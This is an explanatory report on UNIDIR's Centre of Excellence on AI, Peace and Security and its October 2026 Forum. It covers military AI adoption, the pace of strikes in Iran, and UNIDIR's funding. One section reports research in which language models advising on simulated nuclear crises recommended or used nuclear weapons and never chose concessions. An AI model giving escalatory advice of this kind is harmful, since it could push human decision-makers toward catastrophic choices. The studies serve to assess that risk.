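# UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security and its October 2026 Forum

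## What is the Centre, and what was launched in June and October 2026?

The Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security ("the Centre") is a programme of research, meetings and training on the use of artificial intelligence in war and international security. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) opened it in Geneva on 17 June 2026. In October UNIDIR announced that the Centre's Forum, a consultative body of governments, companies, researchers and civil society, would launch on the 22nd. The Centre was four months old by then, but the press reported the announcement as a new UN initiative on military AI, which could easily lead readers to conclude that the Centre also began in October.

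UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the United Nations. It studies weapons, arms control and newer security problems such as cyberattacks and conflict in space. Its staff publish reports, hold conferences, train diplomats and maintain public databases. They do not negotiate treaties, inspect arsenals or service the UN's disarmament meetings. The similarly named UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), part of the UN Secretariat, services those meetings. Robin Geiss, a German international lawyer and former legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, has been UNIDIR's director since April 2021. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed him.

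On its website, UNIDIR describes the Centre as a "global, permanent platform dedicated to advancing AI governance" in peace and security. The Centre is the part of UNIDIR that works on AI, not a separate organisation. UNIDIR leads and manages it, and the staff listed on its page all belong to UNIDIR's existing Security and Technology Programme. UNIDIR divides the Centre's work into "knowledge" (research), "dialogue" (meetings) and "action" (training and practical guidance). The work covers autonomous weapons, military command, disinformation, peace operations, weapons of mass destruction, and general questions such as how to test an AI system before anyone relies on it.

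The June launch partly regrouped existing projects under one name and partly announced plans for more. In the interview that accompanied it, UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Geiss said that the Centre "consolidates and scales" work the institute had been doing for some years. Giacomo Persi Paoli, then head of the Security and Technology Programme, said that it builds on that work and brings research, dialogue and training together under "a single, dedicated framework". He said the plans included guidance for governments writing national AI and defence strategies, more contact with industry, and an AI security lexicon explaining what terms such as "autonomy" and "safety" mean to different users.

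### June 2026: the Centre opens

UNIDIR held two events on 17 June, both at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. The first was a breakfast briefing, organised with Switzerland and Pakistan, which UNIDIR (2026) called a "pre-launch". The agenda, which ran from 8:30 to 9:45, gave Reto Wollenmann, a Swiss foreign ministry adviser, and Husham Ahmed, a Pakistani diplomat, seven minutes between them to describe the role and value they expected the Centre to have. The next item was a five-minute invitation to governments and others to take part in the Forum. The Forum was therefore part of the plan from the first day, and the news in October was that it was about to start.

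The formal launch took place in the evening, at a one-hour reception in the delegates' restaurant. The invitation (UNIDIR, 2026) listed remarks by the Swiss State Secretary, Alexandre Fasel, and some of the Centre's founding partners. An outside report, Digital Watch's *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy* (2026), gives the same date but seems to be based on UNIDIR's own notice.

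That Wednesday was also the last day of the informal exchanges, a three-day UN meeting on military AI, so many of the diplomats who follow the subject were probably already in the city. UNIDIR held its own conference on the Thursday and Friday. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) lists a conversation with Izumi Nakamitsu, the head of UNODA, on the conference's opening day.

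### October 2026: the Forum, and a misleading headline

On Tuesday 20 October, Geiss gave a press conference at UN headquarters in New York. He warned that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in warfare, and said the Forum would launch on Thursday. Most of what the public has read about the Centre comes from two reports of that briefing.

Edith Lederer wrote one of them for the Associated Press, and ABC News ran it that evening as *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Her first two sentences are about a new initiative that the United Nations is launching and that UNIDIR plans to launch on Thursday. She doesn't mention the Centre until the tenth paragraph, where she correctly reports that UNIDIR established it "this summer". In the eleventh, she explains that Thursday's launch is for a new forum within the Centre.

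That account of the dates is accurate, but its order could mislead readers. Someone who reads two paragraphs learns that UNIDIR has a new body for military AI with a launch date of 22 October. If they then look up UNIDIR's work on AI, they will first find the Centre, whose page gives its launch date only as "2026", and might naturally assume that the two are the same.

The headline also spread more widely than the tenth paragraph. Arab News republished the story on 21 October as *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) and highlighted two points above the text, neither of them about the Centre. Observador ran a Portuguese version from the news agency Lusa as *Nova iniciativa da ONU visa abordar usos militares da IA* (2026). In Quebec, Noovo Info ran the story as *Une nouvelle initiative de l'ONU contre les utilisations militaires de l'IA* (2026), a headline that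 describes an initiative *against* military uses of AI, which is much more than Geiss had offered.

The other report is a UN News story, which Global Issues reposted as *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). Its wording on dates is safer, because the statement that the Centre "will launch" a forum on Thursday makes sense only if the Centre already exists.

The two reports also disagree about what the Forum is for. In the UN News version it has three tasks:

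- to develop a framework of responsible behaviour for companies that build military AI;
- to write the AI security lexicon;
- to address the misuse of AI by non-State armed groups, meaning organised armed groups outside any state's forces.

Lederer treats the work on companies and on armed groups as separate efforts that the Centre was starting in the same week, and she says Geiss was "vague" about what the new initiative would do. Her reading fits the June record better in at least one respect, since Persi Paoli had already named the lexicon as a priority for the whole Centre. The Forum may simply be where outsiders comment on projects that UNIDIR's staff carry out.

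Lederer called the Forum the first international forum for the key players on the issue. According to Global Issues, Geiss made the narrower claim that it was the first and only such forum within the UN system. The qualification matters because governments have held summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) outside the UN since 2023.

UNIDIR announced the launch for 22 October, and it probably happened as planned. Nothing suggests a postponement, but there is no firm confirmation either. These reports all date from 20 or 21 October, before the event, and no programme, recording, list of participants or other UNIDIR record of the launch has turned up. The only later item, daryo's *UN Institute Launches Platform for AI and International Security Discussions*, is weak evidence. It is a two-sentence summary, machine-translated from a 25 October report by the Kazakh outlet Ratel.kz,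 and it describes the launch in the past tense. The Kazakh reporters may have known that the event went ahead, or they may have been retelling the announcement. UNIDIR also invites interested organisations to join the Forum on the Centre's page, but it would do that whether the Forum was already meeting or still gathering members.

The Centre's launch date, 17 June 2026, is not in doubt. On 18 November, UNIDIR (2026) posted a page for an event titled "Six months into UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security". That title fits the June date, which puts the six-month mark in mid-December, better than the Forum's October launch, which would put it in April 2027.

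### Terms for what follows

Diplomats use "AI in the military domain" for any use of AI by armed forces. Much of this use does not directly involve firing weapons, such as software that predicts when a truck will need repair, or a program that searches hours of drone footage and marks vehicles for an analyst to check. "Autonomous weapon system" is a much narrower term for a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example would be a drone that compares its camera images with a stored description of a tank and dives on whatever matches, without anyone approving the strike. AsiaOne's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in August the UN and the head of the Red Cross called for urgent negotiations to restrict such weapons and warned that armed forces could soon use them in conflicts.

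The distinction is less clear in practice. If software proposes targets and an officer has only a few seconds to approve each one, the system is not an autonomous weapon under the definition above, because a person acts before every strike. Yet human judgement may count for very little. Much of what Geiss described in New York was of this kind. He spoke of less time between finding a target and striking it, and of forces able to engage more targets in a day than ever before. Rules written only for autonomous weapons could miss such cases, which is one reason the UN now discusses the wider subject as well.

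States take up both subjects in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security. All 193 member states have a seat. The committee meets in New York each autumn. The International Peace Bureau's calendar, *International Disarmament Meetings and Key Dates* (2026), lists the 2026 session in October, the month of Geiss's press conference. Governments submit draft resolutions, negotiate the wording and vote. The drafts that pass go to the full Assembly for a final vote.

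A General Assembly resolution on these subjects is a recommendation, so it cannot oblige an army to change what it does. It can schedule a UN meeting, ask the Secretary-General for a report, or show how many governments hold a view. The June informal exchanges, which states held because resolution 80/58 called for them, are a typical result. A majority can pass such a resolution even if the states with the most advanced weapons object.

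A treaty binds only the states that join it. The most relevant here is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. On 16 November the CCW's members opened a review conference, with delegates from more than 120 states. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports that Guterres urged them in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" on autonomous weapons.

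UNIDIR has no vote in either setting. Its staff can brief the delegates, and the guidelines they are drafting for companies will be voluntary.

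## What problem is the Centre meant to solve?

UNIDIR cannot make rules for military AI, so its case for opening a Centre has to rest on some other need. Geiss and Persi Paoli set out that case in the June interview, and Geiss repeated much of it in New York in October. Their argument has four steps:

1. Armed forces are adopting AI quickly, and rivalry between states pushes them to go faster.
2. This leaves less room for human judgement. It also raises the risk of error and of unintended escalation, in which a conflict grows in ways that neither side planned. The danger extends to nuclear weapons.
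3. The people who could respond work apart, in arms control talks, human rights bodies and meetings on digital policy that have little contact with one another.
4. A permanent place that connects them would therefore help governments to respond.

Most of the argument's urgency comes from the second step, but that step alone does not justify a new institution. If one existing body already dealt with all of military AI, the Centre would add nothing, however severe the dangers. The case depends just as much on the third step, and with so many forums already at work, the field may be less fragmented than Geiss believes. His aim is also modest compared with the dangers he lists. He told UNIDIR's interviewer that the goal was "not a single, unified framework" and that he wanted better coordination, more capacity and better-informed discussion.

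The first two steps are claims about what armies do and what happens as a result. There is now a fair amount of evidence on both, much of it from the war in Iran.

### How far armed forces have adopted AI

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir supplies to American forces. It shows drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen. Computer vision software, which recognises objects in images, picks out possible targets, and the system helps staff rank them and pass them to commanders. Officers call this a decision-support system because a person still makes the decision.

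Maven predates the recent attention to it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, dates its first use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. By September 2026 more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). It is unclear how many of them work on targets.

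Other armies have comparable tools. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which generate targeting recommendations, and Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield data and suggest how to act on it. *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) cites reporting that Russian drones in Ukraine now choose which people to attack. Of these systems, only the drones would count as autonomous weapons.

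UNIDIR's first claim therefore holds for several armies at war but is less certain for the rest. Kahn and her co-authors also write that most military decision-support systems are still in research and development.

### The pace of strikes

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the same total for the first month. The average was roughly 340 to 430 targets a day, depending on which period is right.

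It is harder to establish how much of that came from AI. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the Washington Post, which credited AI with part of the first day's total. But the number of available aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets a force can hit, and planners had presumably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war began. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Kahn and her co-authors, drawing on a Bloomberg report, said the processes had been cut to minutes. Either would be a very large change, though Cooper had an interest in presenting the technology as a success.

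Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven with 20 people performed about as well as the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, far fewer people are looking at each target. Human judgement could therefore shrink even if humans stay in the process.

Speed also has benefits, including protecting people. Brennan cites an Air Force general who said AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which let crews avoid threats. It is less clear whether the speed helped to win the war. By July, according to O'Connor, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, and the fighting continued in November.

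### What happened to human judgement

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check whether the software's proposals were legitimate military targets. "The consequence is that mistakes will be made," he said. Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told Gault that people tend to trust automated systems more when they are tired, stressed and in a hurry, as soldiers in combat often are. Both men offered expert opinion rather than measurements, and neither gave a figure for how long a review takes.

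Claims about review times can also be wrong. Early reports on Lavender described Israeli operators having only seconds to approve each target, but Kahn and colleagues consider this probably incorrect. They attribute Lavender's results to the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept before a strike. If they are right, people did exercise judgement, but much of it only once and in advance, by choosing a threshold that applied to everyone on the list. Whether that counts as human control is debatable, and measuring review times would not settle the question.

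The gravest case from Iran is the bombing of an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war, which O'Connor says killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports citing US officials have confirmed American involvement and attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so AI's role is not established. Outdated intelligence could have led to the same strike without AI.

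Shabibi also describes an earlier case, from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A human made the decision to strike, but only after software had detected the vehicle. According to the survivor, a man named Barakat, the people inside were farm workers on their way home. Barakat lost an arm and the other two died. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

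Shabibi also looked at American operations in Somalia and found no evidence that early Maven reduced civilian harm. The headline makes the stronger claim that harm rose when AI arrived. That may be true, but it does not show that AI was the cause, especially since the number of Maven-assisted strikes is still classified.

Less automation would not always be safer. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor mentions it as a disaster that people caused without AI. Kahn and her co-authors add that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

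### An experiment with future officers

Most of this evidence consists of individual cases and expert opinion, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran an experiment. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the results with those of 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and had to say whether the plane belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as "still undergoing testing", and randomly decided whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

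The main danger the researchers looked for was automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when it is wrong. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Those figures somewhat understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

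The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or ignoring a machine that is right. The researchers counted it in 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the civilians', which would make it far more common than automation bias. But I would not put much weight on that comparison.

The cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the total number of easier rounds they would have played with AI advice, so it probably includes rounds in which their first answer was already right and they had no reason to switch. The researchers accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

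The finding that matters most for policy is that cadets changed their answers more often when they believed the adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they believed it was not (4.6%). Among civilians, how the adviser's testing was described made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%). This is encouraging because it suggests that training can teach people to care about a tool's reliability. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so an empty assurance of testing would have swayed the cadets just as much.

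The results are evidence against the idea that soldiers will simply follow the machine's output, but they cannot show how experienced officers behave in a war. The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit, nobody's life was at stake, and judging ten pictures is very different from working a night shift with hundreds of targets. The civilians also took the test three years earlier than the cadets, before most people had used a chatbot.

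### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Geiss's warning about nuclear weapons is harder to check because governments reveal little about how they use AI in this area. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of any decision to use the weapons. Language models could still influence the analysis those humans receive. They are already part of conventional targeting, and Brennan writes that Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven during the Iran war. Two research teams have studied how such models behave in invented nuclear crises, and their results look contradictory at first.

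*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised a nuclear-armed state by choosing one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers were to threaten or use nuclear weapons, and actual use stayed below 2% for every model.

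The models' answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. Two officials asking the same question could therefore get very different recommendations. However, the most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often.

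In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

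A difference between models cannot fully explain the gap, because GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the gap comes from how the studies counted. Jensen's team counted single answers, while Payne counted games in which a model used the weapons at least once, and his games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would use them at some point in roughly 28% of such games. The rest of the gap, which is most of it, probably comes from the setting, because Payne's models faced an opponent who fought back, and many of them faced a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

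Neither team had people play through the same situations, so these results don't show whether the models are more dangerous than human advisers. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what diplomats do, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Payne's sample is small, and his deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. Newer models have replaced those in both studies. The two studies do support a narrower worry, that a model's advice in a crisis can depend heavily on how someone sets up the question.

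### What is observed and what is forecast

Observers have documented both the spread of AI in targeting and the rapid pace of strikes in Iran. There is good evidence that AI contributed to that pace, though nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much. The evidence that AI has caused particular errors is weaker, because the armies involved hold the records. Escalation caused by AI is still a forecast, with no confirmed case in the wars described above. Geiss was also making a prediction when he told an audience in Beijing that "machine warfare is coming", as Yang (2026) reported in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*.

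In the Associated Press story that ABC News ran, Geiss said it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control", and he described this uncertainty as "the issue we're trying to resolve here". AI is entering many tasks at once, including early warning and reconnaissance, and no single step marks the point where people stop being in charge.

The admission weakens his more dramatic statements, since he cannot know how far human judgement has shrunk if he cannot measure it. But it also strengthens the case for a research centre. Researchers could measure how long an officer spends on each recommendation, how many recommendations officers reject, and how many of the accepted ones later prove wrong. In Beijing, Geiss also suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. They would probably struggle to define them without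 measurements of this kind.

### Three pillars and three areas of work

UNIDIR's remedy includes three pillars of activity: knowledge, dialogue and action. Staff are supposed to do research, watch for new risks, collect good practice, keep discussions going between the large summits and UN meetings, and produce toolkits for officials.

The three areas of work are subjects, and any pillar can apply to any of them:

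- **AI in the military domain** includes command and control, autonomous weapons, the way people and machines work together, and compliance with international law.
- **AI and global security** includes peace operations, cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cross-cutting governance** includes testing, technical standards, transparency, data, human rights and the problem of civilian technology with military uses.

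This is a very wide remit for one programme of a research institute. It follows from Geiss's view that the main concern is the combined effect of AI across many fields. With a remit this wide, the Centre could easily cover too many topics to study each one well.

### One problem, followed through the pillars: testing a targeting aid

Testing illustrates how the pillars are supposed to fit together. UNIDIR lists testing as a governance issue but has not announced a project on the example below.

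Suppose an army buys software that marks military vehicles in drone video. In the seller's tests, it marks 95% of military vehicles and wrongly marks 2% of civilian ones. If half the vehicles in the tests are military, about 98% of the vehicles it marks are military. The army then uses it over a road where only one vehicle in 50 is military. Among 1,000 vehicles, the software marks 19 of the 20 military ones and about 20 of the 980 civilian ones. About half the vehicles it marks are now civilian, even though its error rates are the same as in the tests.

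The "knowledge" task would be to explain problems like this to officials who are not engineers, and to collect methods for dealing with them. Persi Paoli said in June that many of the most advanced practices in testing and risk management were emerging outside the security field, and that the Centre should help bring them into it. UNIDIR has already published some related research. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) introduced a collection of scenarios on autonomous weapons and the laws of war, which testers might adapt. *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026) deals with AI that can carry out longer tasks by itself, where a test of single answers would probably miss a good deal. The West Point results suggest that researchers should also test the software and its operators together, since a mistaken belief that a tool is well tested can change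 how people use it.

"Dialogue" matters because no single party has all the information. The company knows which images it used to train the software, the army knows where it plans to fly the drones, and lawyers know what precautions an attacker must take. Gisel told Gault that some developers work very far from the battlefield and do not necessarily realise how different it is. UNIDIR already has some experience of such dialogue. According to UNIDIR's *AISE Markers Series* (2026), its Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) first met in Italy in March 2024, with Microsoft's support, and chose six priority themes that later shaped a larger conference.

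An army is unlikely to reveal the failure rate of a system it is using, especially to its rivals. Agreement on testing methods is more realistic. The think tank CNAS (2024) recommended that states publish parts of their testing processes, which would let others judge the methods without seeing the results.

"Action" would turn those methods into something a defence ministry could use. UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026) is meant for governments writing such policies and covers technical, legal and political questions. A ministry could require tests with a realistic share of civilian vehicles, repeat them after every software update and keep a record of the marks that operators reject. CNAS also suggested standards for investigating serious incidents, which would apply to a strike like the one in Minab.

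UNIDIR's *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026) emphasises that companies make important design choices long before deployment. Some of the work therefore has to begin at that stage, which the voluntary industry framework is supposed to cover. But buyers influence those choices too. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them". Guidance that led even a few ministries to ask for such features would be a practical result and would not require a treaty.

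## Who runs the Centre, who pays for it, and how permanent is it?

The Centre has no legal status or published budget of its own, so how long it lasts and how much of its remit it can cover depend on UNIDIR. UNIDIR's legal position is fairly secure, but its income is not.

### UNIDIR's legal position

UNIDIR itself started as a temporary arrangement. According to the United Nations (1991), the French president proposed an international institute for disarmament research at a 1978 special session of the General Assembly. The UN set one up in Geneva in October 1980, inside its training institute. In a 1984 document, the UN called this "an interim arrangement", meant to last until the next special session on disarmament.

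In 1982 the UN General Assembly decided that UNIDIR should be autonomous and work closely with the UN's disarmament department, the forerunner of UNODA. Two years later the Assembly adopted a resolution, *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (1984), with UNIDIR's statute as an annex, by 141 votes to 1 with three abstentions.

Autonomy lets UNIDIR's staff publish findings without first getting governments to agree on the wording. Shorna-Kay Richards, a Jamaican ambassador who then chaired UNIDIR's Board of Trustees, said at a seminar that UNIDIR's structure also lets it work more informally than traditional UN bodies, which is useful when a technology changes quickly. The Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Emerging Technology in International Peace and Security* summarises the seminar.

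UNIDIR answers to its Board of Trustees and to the General Assembly, to which its Director reports annually. The Board approves UNIDIR's programme of work and receives financial updates twice a year. Its members also form the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. D. B. Venkatesh Varma of India chaired both 2026 sessions, in January and June (United Nations, 2026).

Geiss's latest report to the Assembly, *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), does not mention the Centre. It is dated 21 July, more than a month after the Centre opened, and includes plans for 2026 and 2027, but it mostly covers 2025, which may explain the omission. Geiss does record that the Board approved the continuation of UNIDIR's five research programmes, including the Security and Technology Programme, which houses the Centre. There is no sign of a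 separate Board decision on the Centre or of an Assembly resolution creating it. UNIDIR probably needed neither to regroup its own projects.

### Who runs the Centre

UNIDIR has also given the Centre an advisory council, meant to provide expert input. UNIDIR does not name the council's members on the Centre's page, and no list appears to be public. Outsiders cannot tell whether the council includes military officers, company employees or critics of military AI, or whether it has met.

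The person in charge of the Centre's daily work has changed since the launch. By October, the Centre's page listed Francesca Bosco as acting head of the Security and Technology Programme, in place of Persi Paoli. UNIDIR does not appear to have explained the change publicly, and the word "acting" suggests that it has not yet made a permanent appointment.

The programme is UNIDIR's largest. According to UNIDIR, it had the equivalent of 20.5 full-time positions in 2025, out of 77 across the institute. Its staff also work on cybersecurity and quantum computing, so the number available for AI must be lower.

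UNIDIR hires its researchers as individual contractors through another UN agency. It reserves UN staff contracts for heads of programme, their deputies and core administrative positions. In the Security and Technology Programme, 16 of the 20.5 positions are contractor positions.

These contracts cost UNIDIR less, but they expose the researchers to currency risk. UNIDIR pays them in dollars, but many live in Geneva and spend Swiss francs, so their pay buys less when the dollar weakens, as it has. UNIDIR gave small raises each year from 2023 to 2025 but has not budgeted for one in 2026. Geiss acknowledges that this makes it harder to keep the best people. The problem is probably worse for AI specialists, who can often earn far more in industry.

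### Where UNIDIR's money comes from

UNIDIR's revenue fell from $14.3 million in 2024 to $12.7 million in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 revenue came from voluntary contributions, as the breakdown below shows.

| Source of revenue, 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions, after refunds | $11.07 million | 87% |
| UN regular budget | $0.79 million | 6% |
| Other UN bodies and funds | $0.30 million | 2% |
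| Investments and other income | $0.57 million | 4% |

All member states must pay into the UN's regular budget. The Assembly raised UNIDIR's share in late 2021, and UNIDIR reported that the money would cover the Director, one senior administrator, quarterly briefings for diplomats and three events a year in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. UNIDIR depends on donors for everything else. The regular budget therefore supports the Centre only by paying for any time the Director and the administrator spend on it.

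At the Assembly's request, the UN assessed UNIDIR's needs in December 2024 and concluded that the regular budget should support five more posts, including three heads of programme. One of those three posts might have covered the person who now runs the Centre. But the UN had a funding crisis in early 2025, and by 2026 UNIDIR was trying to protect the money it already had.

UNIDIR has many donors, but a few of them give most of its voluntary money. It had more donors in 2024 than in any earlier year (UNIDIR, 2025), and the 2025 total of 44 was the second highest. In 2025 the European Union, Germany, Switzerland, Norway and Italy together gave about 60% of the voluntary money, while Sri Lanka gave $626 and Cameroon $620. Microsoft, the only company on the list, gave $250,000. A decision by one or two of the largest donors would affect UNIDIR's budget far more than the loss of 20 small ones.

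Donors also limit how UNIDIR can use the money. In 2025 they tied 44% of it tightly to particular purposes and assigned another 49% more loosely to research programmes. Only 7% came with no conditions. In 2024 UNIDIR warned the Assembly that unstable voluntary funding and a years-long decline in unconditional money put its autonomy at risk as well as its finances. The figures have improved slightly since then. Programme funding is also reasonably useful to the Centre, because staff can move it between AI projects as priorities change.

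### Who supports the Centre itself

UNIDIR hasn't published the Centre's costs. If spending were proportional to staff numbers, the whole Security and Technology Programme would cost roughly $4 million a year, and the Centre would account for part of that. This estimate is crude because programmes spend different amounts on conferences and travel.

It is also unclear who pays for the Centre. UNIDIR did not name the Centre's "founding partners" in its invitation to the June reception. Switzerland and Pakistan are the governments most visibly associated with the Centre. In 2025 Switzerland gave UNIDIR $952,639 and Pakistan gave $5,000, both for the institute as a whole, so Pakistan's support is evidently more political than financial.

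A newer donor, the Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva, may be more important. It gave UNIDIR $1.2 million in the first three months of 2026, more than any other donor except the European Union. The foundation was created in July 2025 to preserve Geneva's position as a centre of international cooperation, according to Spheriq's *Fondation pour l'adaptation de la Genève internationale*. The Swiss foreign ministry has a right to be consulted on the projects the foundation funds.

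In early 2026 the foundation approved nine projects worth 13.5 million Swiss francs (Geneva Solutions, 2026). UNIDIR's grant was presumably for one of them. Some or all of the grant was plausibly for the Centre, because a new AI centre in Geneva would fit the foundation's purpose very well and the money arrived a few months before the Centre opened. No published document confirms this.

UNIDIR also raises money separately for some of the Centre's activities. In April, UNIDIR (2026) asked for contributions to its conference on AI, security and ethics, which its website now lists under the Centre. It set no minimum sum, and donors could have their logos on the event's page.

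### Have all five nuclear powers paid for it?

In an Associated Press story that ABC News ran, Lederer introduces the Centre and then reports that Geiss said at his October press conference that "it" had received funding from all five major nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. If "it" means the Centre, rivals in military AI are jointly paying for a centre devoted to that subject.

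UNIDIR's own funding records support a weaker claim. *Funding and support* lists the same five countries, the permanent members of the Security Council, among UNIDIR's 2025 donors. Geiss's July report adds that this was the fourth year in a row that all five had donated. Both statements are about UNIDIR's funding, not the Centre's, and the 2025 money came before the Centre existed.

| Contributions to UNIDIR | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
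|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $388,085 | $191,436 |
| France | $201,266 | none |
| United States | $149,589 | $100,000 |
| Russia | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| China | $20,000 | none |

Together the five gave about $859,000 in 2025, less than 8% of voluntary contributions before refunds. UNIDIR refunded the United States $299,830 that year, about twice what the United States gave, so it was arguably not a net contributor. UNIDIR does not explain the refund, which may have been unspent money from an earlier project.

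The published figures for 2026 stop in March, when France and China had not yet paid anything that year. UNIDIR expected more from France, and China may have contributed since. Some of the five could also have given money to the Security and Technology Programme that later helped to pay for the Centre. Geiss's statement might therefore be loosely true of the Centre. But the simplest explanation is that he was talking about UNIDIR, or that Lederer's paraphrase lost the distinction between the two. The evidence shows that all five fund UNIDIR, which runs the Centre, but not that any of them has paid for the Centre specifically.

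Even that helps UNIDIR, since it can approach all five governments as donors. Contributions of this size don't show that the governments agree about military AI, and their votes at the UN are a better guide to that.

### What "permanent" means

In its notice for the June briefing, UNIDIR (2026) used "permanent" mainly to contrast the Centre with summits and UN meetings, which end after a few days. The word is fair in that sense, because the Centre has staff who work on AI all year.

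The Centre lacks the legal protection that UNIDIR itself has. The General Assembly adopted UNIDIR's statute, so a Secretary-General who wanted to end the institute's autonomy would presumably have to go back to the member states. But a future director could probably rename the Centre or fold it into another programme with the Board's agreement and without a vote by governments.

No donor has publicly promised to fund the Centre for a fixed number of years, and UNIDIR's accounts show no endowment for it. The closest thing to a long-term commitment is UNIDIR's strategy for 2026–2030, which makes the governance of emerging technologies one of three main areas of work. This suggests AI will remain a priority through 2030, but the strategy does not guarantee funding.

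UNIDIR expects revenue of $14.1 million in 2026, slightly more than it plans to spend and a clear improvement on 2025. However, it lists the year's needs as $16.9 million on its funding page, which matches the more ambitious of the two budgets it prepared. For 2027 it projects revenue of only $10.2 million and spending of $14.4 million. The $4.2 million deficit would reduce its balance from $10.6 million to $6.4 million.

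UNIDIR could survive one year with a deficit of this size, but a second would leave it with about $2.2 million, the bottom of the range it wants to hold in reserve. UNIDIR calls the projection conservative, and donors may still pledge more for 2027, so the forecast is better evidence that UNIDIR cannot plan far ahead than that it is about to run out of money.

The UN's cash shortage adds to the uncertainty. UNIDIR did not receive its full regular-budget payment for 2025 until late in the year, and it has asked for an exemption from a 20% cut that the UN has applied more widely. The cut would cost about $157,000, or roughly 1% of UNIDIR's revenue, so it would not threaten the Centre directly. But it would reduce the regular-budget payment to $629,154, which is less than the $718,582 that the two salaries it covers came to in 2025. UNIDIR would have to find the difference elsewhere or give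 up some of what the money pays for.

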